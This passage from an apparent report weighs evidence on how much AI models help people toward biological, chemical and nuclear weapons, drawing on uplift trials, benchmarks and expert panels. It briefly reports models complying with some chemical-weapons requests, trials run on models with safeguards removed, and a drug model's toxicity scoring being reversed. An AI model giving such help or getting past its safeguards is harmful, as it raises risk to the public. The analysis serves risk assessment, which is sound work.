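METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on this test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later gave the test to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments.

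| Who took the test | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| o3 alone | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

The first two Claude scores come from the report Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the third from its report on Mythos 5.1 in September. Testers used different set-ups, so small gaps between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

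The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so a virologist with more time might do much better than 22%. Even so, with AI the novices went from scoring far below the experts to slightly above them, though they still did much worse than o3 did alone. Novices have no good way of knowing when to overrule a model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some participants did not trust the models enough.

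### Plans on paper

The first controlled trials asked people to plan an attack in writing. In the RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

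OpenAI published a bigger study in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models are more than three years old.

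By 2025 the difference between people with and without AI was much larger. In a trial that Anthropic describes in its report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten members. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a list of key steps. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

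Anthropic calculates an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 by dividing the average score of participants who used the model by the average score of those who worked without AI. This does not mean that people with AI were two and a half times as likely to produce a workable plan. Every participant made critical errors, with or without AI.

The figure is also imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way for each average. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

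Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell just under 2.8, and Anthropic released it with extra safeguards as a precaution. The threshold of 5 was a poor choice if Anthropic meant it as the same ratio of marks, because the internet group scored 25%, and even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have given an uplift of only 4.

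Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the contrast with RAND's result to better models. That is plausible, but the two trials also used different tasks, participants and graders. Anthropic's own series is better evidence, because Deloitte graded the plans for three models against the same list. The uplift was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The groups were small, but the order is consistent with stronger models helping more.

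Anthropic used a harder task to test Mythos Preview. It recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence, and gave them 16 hours to write a full laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their procedures, while those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But even the best procedure contained two critical errors.

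In an exception to the trend, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Each group had only about ten people, so the extra day or a few strong participants could matter as much as the model.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent with extra tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 errors, about as many as biologists made when they used it. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do by itself, at least on paper.

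Much of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which tests its own products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, though it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic has reason to play down the danger of a model it wants to sell, but also to stress dangers that its safeguards address. Its use of outside graders helps, though other researchers cannot see the material they work from.

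### At the laboratory bench

Three trials have tested whether AI helps people do the practical work. Anthropic ran the smallest in 2024, with eight people and some basic laboratory procedures. It found no evidence that AI helped. As Anthropic notes, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so AI had little room to improve the results. The trial suggests that beginners can pick up simple laboratory skills without a teacher.

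The Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a slightly larger pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Over three days, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a form of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1.

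Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would favour the AI group by this much about a quarter of the time. On a second attempt, one more person succeeded in each group, bringing the totals to four with AI and two without. The paper gives the total without AI as three, which does not match its own account of who succeeded.

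Romero-Severson and colleagues consider their observations more useful than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling them to press a red button that their machines didn't have. Switching to o1 largely solved this, but its long answers slowed people down. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so both groups' success rates are probably higher than they would have been without this help.

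Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 beginners is much stronger evidence. Most of its five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with AI and five without it did so.

People with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the full one, because the people who stayed to the end in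 the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could slightly lower the chance of success or substantially raise it. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for estimating the likely size of the effect than for testing whether there is one.

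AI companies, including Anthropic, helped pay for this trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other funder was Sentinel Bio, a charity that works on pandemic prevention. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board. But the team registered its main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. These precautions leave less room for bias than there is in the companies' own trials.

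### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, but novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

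Only ten of the study's 57 participants answered the written questions. They came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks, usually one each. The ten answered many questions, which makes the averages steadier, but ten people are a narrow sample of how novices use AI.

On one long virology problem, participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, although AI had helped on other tasks. All of them had received the scientific paper that explained the method. Zhang and colleagues think this removed AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the paper. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of AI's benefit on other tasks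 came from finding information rather than applying it.

Zhang and colleagues state that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, a finding that has also drawn attention. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, and someone who did not mention a refusal may not have asked for anything a model would refuse.

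### Why the gains look smaller in the laboratory

Part of the difference between the written and laboratory results comes from scoring. Researchers give credit for partial progress in written trials, but the main laboratory result counts only people who finished. Using both measures for each trial makes the results more similar.

| Trial | Partial progress | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans with Claude Opus 4 | Average mark of 63% with AI, 25% without | Critical errors in every plan |
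| Written procedures with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 critical errors on average, 6.6 with an older model | Critical errors in every procedure |
| Laboratory trial with 153 beginners | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

In all three trials, people got further with AI or with a better model, but they were no more likely to get everything right. Help with the early steps could still matter outside a trial. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, or might stay stuck at the same place for good.

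Ratios also exaggerate the contrast between the computer-based and laboratory tests. AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions by about 12 percentage points, which more than tripled it because novices without AI answered so few correctly. In the laboratory, AI raised the share of people who could grow cells by 13.5 percentage points, but this was an increase of only a quarter because more than half could do it without AI. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Measured in percentage points, AI's effect on growing cells was about as large as its average effect on the computer-based questions. But AI seemed to help more with growing cells than with any other laboratory task, and the harder tasks showed no comparable gain.

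A real gap probably remains after these corrections. Many biologists would explain the gap by saying that hands-on skill is the true barrier and that a chatbot cannot supply it. Others reply that the laboratory trials used weak models and too few people to detect AI's benefit.

Several observations from the large trial support the first explanation. Participants preferred YouTube to any AI model, and those who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

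But a lack of hands-on skill explains less of the failure than one might expect, since most beginners learned to grow cells. They did much worse at assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right fragments and chemicals from a long list and the models often gave wrong answers. They failed at this step because they lacked knowledge, so better models could correct the problem.

The trials were small and the models are now old, but this second explanation cannot account for the gap between the laboratory and computer results. Zhang and colleagues' computer study used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had fewer participants than the large laboratory trial. The plausible ranges from the two studies barely overlap. For a beginner who starts at 5% accuracy, the computer study's range starts at about a 2.4-fold gain, while the laboratory range goes no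 higher than 2.6-fold. The 2025 models very probably helped novices more on computer tasks than in laboratory work.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help to distinguish between the two explanations. The benefit should be larger than before if wrong answers caused most of the failures, and about the same if the main cause was a lack of dexterity and judgement. The evidence so far suggests that both contribute, in proportions that vary by task.

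How people use AI also matters, because beginners often do not know what to ask. They could learn some of this with practice, and a model that asks them good questions could help further.

### Help for trained scientists

Experts may gain more from AI than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the benefit depends on what users already know, and that experts can use AI to work in neighbouring fields. In OpenAI's early study, the biologists gained more than the students, although both gains could have been due to chance.

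Anthropic has tested this most directly by asking specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with a model and then rate how much it helped. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that only a few experts in the world could offer. In April 2026, more than a dozen experts gave Mythos Preview a median rating of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, the highest rating it received.

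The specialists agreed that the model could condense weeks of reading into one session and that it helped most in subjects the user knew least. They also agreed that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that would work, and that it presented guesses as confidently as established facts. One expert warned that the model might only seem most helpful in unfamiliar subjects, because people are least able to notice its mistakes there.

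In September, biologists gave Mythos 5.1 the same median rating of 2. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. AI's value to experts may have levelled off, but a five-point scale is too coarse to show gradual improvement, and experts who use AI every day may expect more of it than they did in April. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Anthropic judged in its June report that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for any earlier model.

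A harmless exercise suggests that AI can partly replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other teams beat one specialist team on every measure.

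Every team had AI, so the exercise cannot show how much of this was due to the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but people often misjudge what they could have done. The plans were also only on paper. Specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed, and such problems could be decisive in a laboratory.

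Some evidence also comes from real laboratory experiments. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a standard method for copying DNA over several rounds. The model proposed changes, received the results and proposed more. The project shows that a model can use laboratory results, but it had no comparison group of scientists working without AI, so it does not show how much faster or better GPT-5 made the work.

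### Specialised biological tools

All of these trials used general-purpose models. Tools that design proteins or genomes raise a different concern, because they might help a skilled person make something that does not exist in nature. Hardly any studies have compared people who have these tools with people who do not, and the evidence is mostly demonstrations and surveys.

The most prominent demonstration came in September 2025. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The designs were new, though they followed the general plan of a small virus that biologists have studied for decades.

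The experiment showed that AI can write a whole working genome for a very simple virus. It did not show that AI can do this for a virus that infects people, since Evo's developers had left such viruses out of its training data. The researchers could test hundreds of designs safely and quickly because the virus is harmless to humans and the bacteria it infects grow overnight. Someone designing a human virus would have no such easy test. About 95% of the designs failed, even though experts chose which ones to build.

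The work still matters for policy because other people can build on it. The news site Forkast points out that anyone can download Evo 2, and reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University called for urgent attention to the safety questions it raises. A determined group would not have to repeat the original research, but it would need suitable data, a laboratory and people who know what to do with a failed design.

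The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both high-risk and open to everyone. The report also cites a survey which found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

A rating of misuse potential is an assessor's judgement of what a tool could contribute, not a measurement of how much it helps anyone. The 3% figure counts every tool equally, including many that need no safeguards because they do nothing dangerous, so the share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be more informative. The surveys still show that most developers of these tools do not control who uses them, so limiting misuse depends largely on other barriers.

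General-purpose models are also starting to do the work of the specialised tools. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has a test in which people or models study measurements from a set of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences will perform, and design better ones. Fifty-seven people with strong backgrounds in biology and machine learning have taken it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction.

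People had only two or three hours, so the test measures quick work rather than the best a team could do in a month. Anthropic calls this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological threats. The result makes the difficulty of using specialised tools less reassuring, because a person who could not build or run one may now be able to ask a general-purpose model to do the analysis.

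### Evidence from real use

Trials measure what happens when researchers ask people to use AI, not whether anyone who wants a biological weapon is using AI to get one. The evidence on that comes mainly from AI companies and security services.

A company's misuse report, such as the one Anthropic published in September 2026, draws on activity the company detected on its own service. It can show that people asked for certain kinds of help, but usually not whether they meant to act, since students, novelists and safety testers also ask alarming questions. The company also cannot see what users do after they close the chat, or what people ask models they have downloaded and run themselves. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse, more users or better detection.

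Security services can investigate what suspects do outside their conversations with an AI. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than companies do about what hostile groups intend. A public warning, such as the one the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave in October 2026, may therefore rest on stronger evidence than any company has. But a speech rarely includes enough detail for outsiders to check how many cases it is based on or how far they had got.

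Uplift is hard to measure from either source, because that would require knowing what the same people would have managed without AI. If police arrest someone who used a chatbot to research toxins, the chat log may be enough to prove interest and intent. To find out whether the chatbot made a difference, investigators would have to compare its answers with what the suspect already knew and could have found with a search engine or in a library.

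## What is known about AI and chemical weapons?

There is a long record of real chemical attacks but little testing of AI in this area. Known chemical plots by non-state groups outnumber biological ones by more than four to one, and states have used chemical weapons too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014, but the Assad government continued to use chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a toxic chemical in Ukraine.

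Researchers have evaluated chemical risks from AI less than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As a rough measure, the contents list of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview shows about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biological risk. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper on machine learning in chemistry, describes a similar imbalance over two decades of work on research that people could misuse. One reason to test biology first is that an engineered disease, unlike a poison, could spread around the world. But this focus leaves assessors with little evidence about chemical risks.

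### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons is a demonstration that Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues published in 2022. They used a commercial model that generates new drug molecules, scores each one and searches for others that score better. Such a model normally gives a molecule a lower score if it is likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed that part of the scoring, so that likely toxicity raised the score.

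An AI model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the details needed to repeat the work.

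The demonstration showed that people can easily redirect a tool built for medicine to search for toxic molecules. Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so their toxicity is unconfirmed. The known agents on the list suggest that the search was moving toward toxic molecules, but they are weak evidence that the new ones are toxic.

Models can predict toxicity fairly accurately. The OPCW's March 2026 report on AI cites a set of models that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time. The 87% is the average of the share of toxic chemicals the models identified as toxic and the share of harmless ones they identified as harmless.

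Even at that accuracy, most warnings can be false if the property is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are extremely toxic, the rest are harmless, and a model correctly classifies 87% of each group. It would flag 87 toxic candidates and 1,287 harmless ones, so only about one in 16 flagged candidates would be toxic. The true share among the candidates from the 2022 search could be much higher, since that search was designed to find toxic molecules, but only laboratory work could establish it.

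### Planning tools and signs of misuse

A person who has chosen a molecule still has to work out how to make it. Chemists increasingly do this with AI programs that work backwards from the target molecule to simpler ingredients and suggest a series of reactions. The programs learn from large collections of past experiments which reactions are likely to work.

The OPCW asked 15 specialists to spend 2025 studying AI. They concluded that AI tools can make planning easier and faster for someone trying to make a highly toxic chemical. Such a person used to need long experience of fixing failed reactions, improving them and scaling them up, but AI can now help choose a route and the reaction conditions. The specialists also warned that AI agents can pursue a goal for long periods with little guidance, trying several approaches at once.

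These findings come from published research and 26 presentations, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements of how much AI helps people make chemical weapons. They are also mostly about planning. A program that suggests a good synthesis route does not provide the ingredients, and the route may fail when someone tries it.

Access to the tools varies widely. Some companies offer them online with little or no check on who uses them, and anyone can run the open-source versions on their own computer. The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of suppliers and make them aware of the risks. It also described measures suppliers could take, such as verifying users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals, and testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. A company can apply these measures to its own service, but identity checks and blocked requests do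 little to control software people have already downloaded.

The group also wants the OPCW to develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of requests to planning tools, sensitive requests from users who hide their identities, and work on toxic chemicals or new ingredients with no legitimate purpose. But honest chemists vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, five of whom want a weapon, and an alarm catches four of the five but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,004 people, 1,000 of them innocent. Such a warning sign could help investigators who already have another reason for suspicion, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

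### Tests of knowledge and refusal

Most chemical tests of general-purpose models measure a model's knowledge or whether it refuses to answer. One widely used test, WMDP-Chem, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every leading model scored significantly above the expert baseline of 43.3% on this test. The report concluded that current models could make hazardous chemical knowledge readily accessible, lowering the barriers to misuse.

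The test cannot fully support that conclusion. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so 43.3% is a low bar. The way a multiple-choice question is written can also make its answer easier to guess. On the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues examined, always choosing the longest option would have beaten the chemistry experts' score. As with other knowledge tests, a high score does not mean a person could use the answers.

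WMDP-Chem is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, includes results from the test but cautions that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to develop or use chemical weapons. For biology, the report also draws on evidence of how much AI helps people, whereas its chemical assessment combines the knowledge test with tests of refusal and harmful assistance.

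Refusal tests measure a model's willingness to help. In the 2025 report, three models refused only 1.3% to 3.3% of a set of dangerous chemical requests. Those models are now old, but Anthropic found that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also sometimes gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development when operating a computer, as reported in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Neither result measures uplift, because a model can agree to help and then give useless advice.

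osint4cbrne's *Mind the Chemical Gap* describes two larger chemical tests. ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 prompts about chemicals' properties, their legal status and how to make them. SOSBench has 3,000 prompts across six scientific fields, including chemistry. The blog points out that such tests cover knowledge, reasoning and refusal, but not whether AI could help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme in public records. A model that is good at this could reduce the risk, so a full assessment would have to include that ability.

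### Three experts who disagreed

The most direct recent evidence on chemical uplift comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Three chemistry experts worked with the model on scenarios for a catastrophic attack, then rated its help on the same 0-to-4 scale the biologists used. Two gave it a 3, which means they considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

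If the first two chemistry experts both gave a score of 3, the chemistry median was 3, higher than the biologists' median of 2. This does not show that AI helps more with chemical weapons, because the median would have been 0 if one of those two experts had agreed with the third. The experts may have disagreed because they had different specialities, chose different scenarios or differed in their skill with AI, and a panel of three is too small to separate these explanations.

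The automated weapons tests Anthropic describes in this part of its assessment are all biological, so it has no automated chemical test to compare with the panel. Its tests of the model's general scientific ability include organic chemistry, but they are not tests of misuse.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on so few experts and for not disclosing any independent check of its conclusions about these weapons.

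No published uplift trial appears to be devoted to chemistry. The chemical exercise in Gupta and colleagues' study involved only written plans. Unpublished results may exist, since Signature Science (2026), a US contractor, advertises that it designs tests of how much AI helps with biological and chemical laboratory work.

### Does it matter if AI can invent new chemical weapons?

In response to the 2022 demonstration, sceptics make a strong case that attackers don't need new chemicals. States developed effective agents decades ago, and their behaviour is known from long experience. A new molecule's toxicity is only predicted, so someone would have to find a way to make it, confirm that it is as toxic as predicted, and check that it has the other properties a weapon needs. A small group that wants to hurt people has little reason to do that research.

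A state might have more reason to use AI to find new chemical agents. OPCW advisers estimate that thousands of chemicals resemble known agents and may be similarly lethal, yet fall outside current controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held as a weapon, so a new agent would still be illegal. But authorities also work from lists of specific chemicals and might be slower to notice an unlisted one. A state could also afford the laboratory work that turns a prediction into a usable agent.

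The 2022 demonstration is therefore more relevant to well-funded weapons programmes than to terrorism. Defenders can use the same methods, and the OPCW group recommended using AI to identify dangerous chemicals in advance and predict how to detect them.

### The case that AI adds little

The sceptical case rests on practical obstacles as well as on novelty. A group that chooses a known agent must still obtain controlled ingredients, avoid poisoning its own members and spread the chemical effectively. AI can offer advice on these problems, but it cannot supply the ingredients or do the physical work. Past chemical attacks rarely caused mass casualties, which suggests that the hardest part often came after a group already had a toxic chemical.

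The choices of past attackers also support this view. Ash Jogalekar notes in a 2025 opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that lone attackers interested in weapons of mass destruction have relied on crude plant toxins for more than two decades. If they chose these toxins because they were easy to get, better chemistry advice might not have changed their plans. Syria's government also carried out its chemical attacks without today's AI.

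### The case that AI adds more than tests reveal

Jogalekar himself argues the opposite, that AI makes an attack with a nerve agent "marginally but consequentially more probable". On this view, attackers settled for crude toxins because anything better was too difficult, and AI could make better weapons easier to produce. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, similarly warned on 5 December 2026 that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Her warning expresses concern but does not measure the risk.

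The argument is plausible because a chemical project faces several moderate obstacles rather than one overwhelming one. If AI raised the chance of passing two of them from 50% to 70% each and didn't affect the others, the overall chance of success would nearly double (0.7² ÷ 0.5² = 1.96). This assumes that the people who pass only because of AI are as able as those who would have passed without it.

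Knowledge tests would miss much of this help. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 in chemistry and biology considered it very strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tests also tend to examine one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several.

People with some scientific training may benefit most from AI. Experts found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses about yields and doses as facts. It also played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily changed the plan. Users who knew how to question the model were more likely to catch its mistakes. A chemistry graduate might therefore get far more out of it than a beginner, who could cause a serious accident by following a bad answer.

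Anthropic also asked a group of its science fellows to design a new or enhanced chemical or biological weapon with a model's help. The model contributed substantially to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements. Anthropic did not report the chemical and biological designs separately.

Researchers also disagree about how much hands-on experience matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes succeed at difficult chemistry. But it is a single case that became known because he succeeded, and he was making an explosive,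 not a poison that he would have had to contain and disperse. He also did it without a modern AI model, so the case could equally suggest that such people don't need one.

The sceptical case is convincing for new molecules, at least for small groups. It is weaker for the steps between choosing a known agent and using it, because hardly anyone has measured how much AI helps with them.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

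The two views predict different results in studies that researchers could carry out without making anything dangerous.

| Evidence | If AI adds little | If AI adds more than tests reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trial in which chemistry graduates make an unfamiliar but harmless compound | Similar success with AI and with the internet alone | More people succeed with AI, or recover from failed steps |
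| A written test in which people diagnose failed harmless reactions | People with AI do no better than people with good reference books | People with AI find more faults and accept few wrong answers |
| Police files on chemical plots | Plotters who used AI fail at the same stages as earlier plotters | Plotters who used AI get past stages that stopped similar groups |

The laboratory trial should include beginners as well as graduates, because the two views differ most over people with some training. If AI raised the graduates' success rate from 30% to 45% and left the beginners' rate at 10%, detecting the 15-point difference between the two effects would take about 220 people in each of four groups, or nearly 900 in all, by the same standard approximation as before. The written test would be far cheaper and could come first, though it would not measure handling skill.

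Even a good laboratory trial would not measure how hard it is to obtain controlled ingredients and disperse the product. Police files could cover those stages, but cases are rare and it would be hard to isolate AI's contribution to each one. Non-state groups have used chemical agents only a few times a year on average since 1990, so it could take decades for attack statistics to reveal a doubling in the share of uses that cause mass casualties.

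### Why biology results do not transfer

Good tests of AI models' chemical weapons abilities are lacking, and biological tests may be used as a guide instead. osint4cbrne reports that OpenAI's safety framework puts biological and chemical abilities in one category and uses biological tests to decide when a model has reached a higher risk level. Anthropic also has a single threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it.

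Findings from biology are not a reliable guide to chemical weapons because the practical tasks are too different. In the large laboratory trial, AI seemed to help beginners most with growing cells, which has no counterpart in chemistry. The models' mistakes with DNA fragments may not carry over either, because chemists face different choices, and planning tools trained on large collections of reactions might handle those better.

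A small sample of a living organism can grow into a large one, but making more of a chemical requires buying and processing more ingredients. Controls on purchases therefore matter more for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and so does AI's ability to help with procurement, which laboratory trials in biology have not measured.

A mistake with a highly toxic chemical may injure or kill the person working with it. A mistake in biology may kill or contaminate the cells, but the person can usually start again. A tenfold error in an AI model's advice could therefore end a chemical project but delay a biology student by only a week.

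The danger of the work and the controls on ingredients may make AI less helpful in chemistry than in biology, but plentiful reaction data and well-documented methods may make it more helpful. A shared threshold for both fields is a reasonable precaution if biological ability develops first, because safeguards for both then start early. But if a model became dangerous in chemistry first, a company that relied on biological tests would have no warning.

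## What can be known about AI and nuclear weapons?

Secrecy limits what tests can show about AI's role in building nuclear weapons, and those tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI could help start a nuclear war.

### Why material matters more than knowledge

Specialists usually see fissile material as the main barrier to a nuclear weapon, and it is also the part of a programme that outsiders can most easily detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium gives off detectable traces or needs large, visible plants. The final step, turning the material into a weapon, can take place in a small laboratory. International monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material.

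The partly declassified Nth Country Experiment is the best-known historical evidence that knowledge is the lesser obstacle. In 1964, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only published literature. About three years later, the laboratory concluded that they had produced a credible design. They had no fissile material, and nobody built the weapon.

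If trained physicists could get that far with a 1960s library, a language model that explains the same literature probably adds little to what such people can eventually do, though it might save them a lot of time. It could make more difference to people without that training. But the experiment, like today's written trials, tested only a plan on paper.

AI could still weaken the material barrier indirectly. Allison and Herzog expect that language models will be able to advise on producing fissile material, and that advanced manufacturing will let countries make some parts that export controls now keep from them. They note that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models at mathematics, coding and science, which weapons work also uses, though none has a commercial reason to build an AI tool for making bombs. Allison and Herzog cap AI's contribution in their calculations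 because better advice cannot remove the physical limits on production.

### What the US government tests, and what outsiders can check

Because weapon design is classified, few organizations can check how much a model knows about it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads, is one of them and has worked with Anthropic since 2024. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the NNSA evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks but shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it. Anthropic does not publish the results.

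In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the NNSA, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure depends heavily on which conversations the testers chose, because a reactor engineering student and someone planning a weapon may ask similar questions.

Outsiders can confirm that the partnership exists and that Claude refuses an obviously dangerous question. But they don't know what the NNSA asked, how well the models answered, or what result would have delayed a release, so they cannot tell whether the models contain little information about weapons or contain a lot that safeguards effectively block.

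Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of a model's correct answers would confirm which parts of the open literature are right. But the NNSA could safely publish the basic conditions of each test, as AI companies are meant to do under the STREAM standard, and whether the result crossed a threshold set in advance. Outsiders could then at least follow changes from one model to the next.

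### Hiding a programme and finding one

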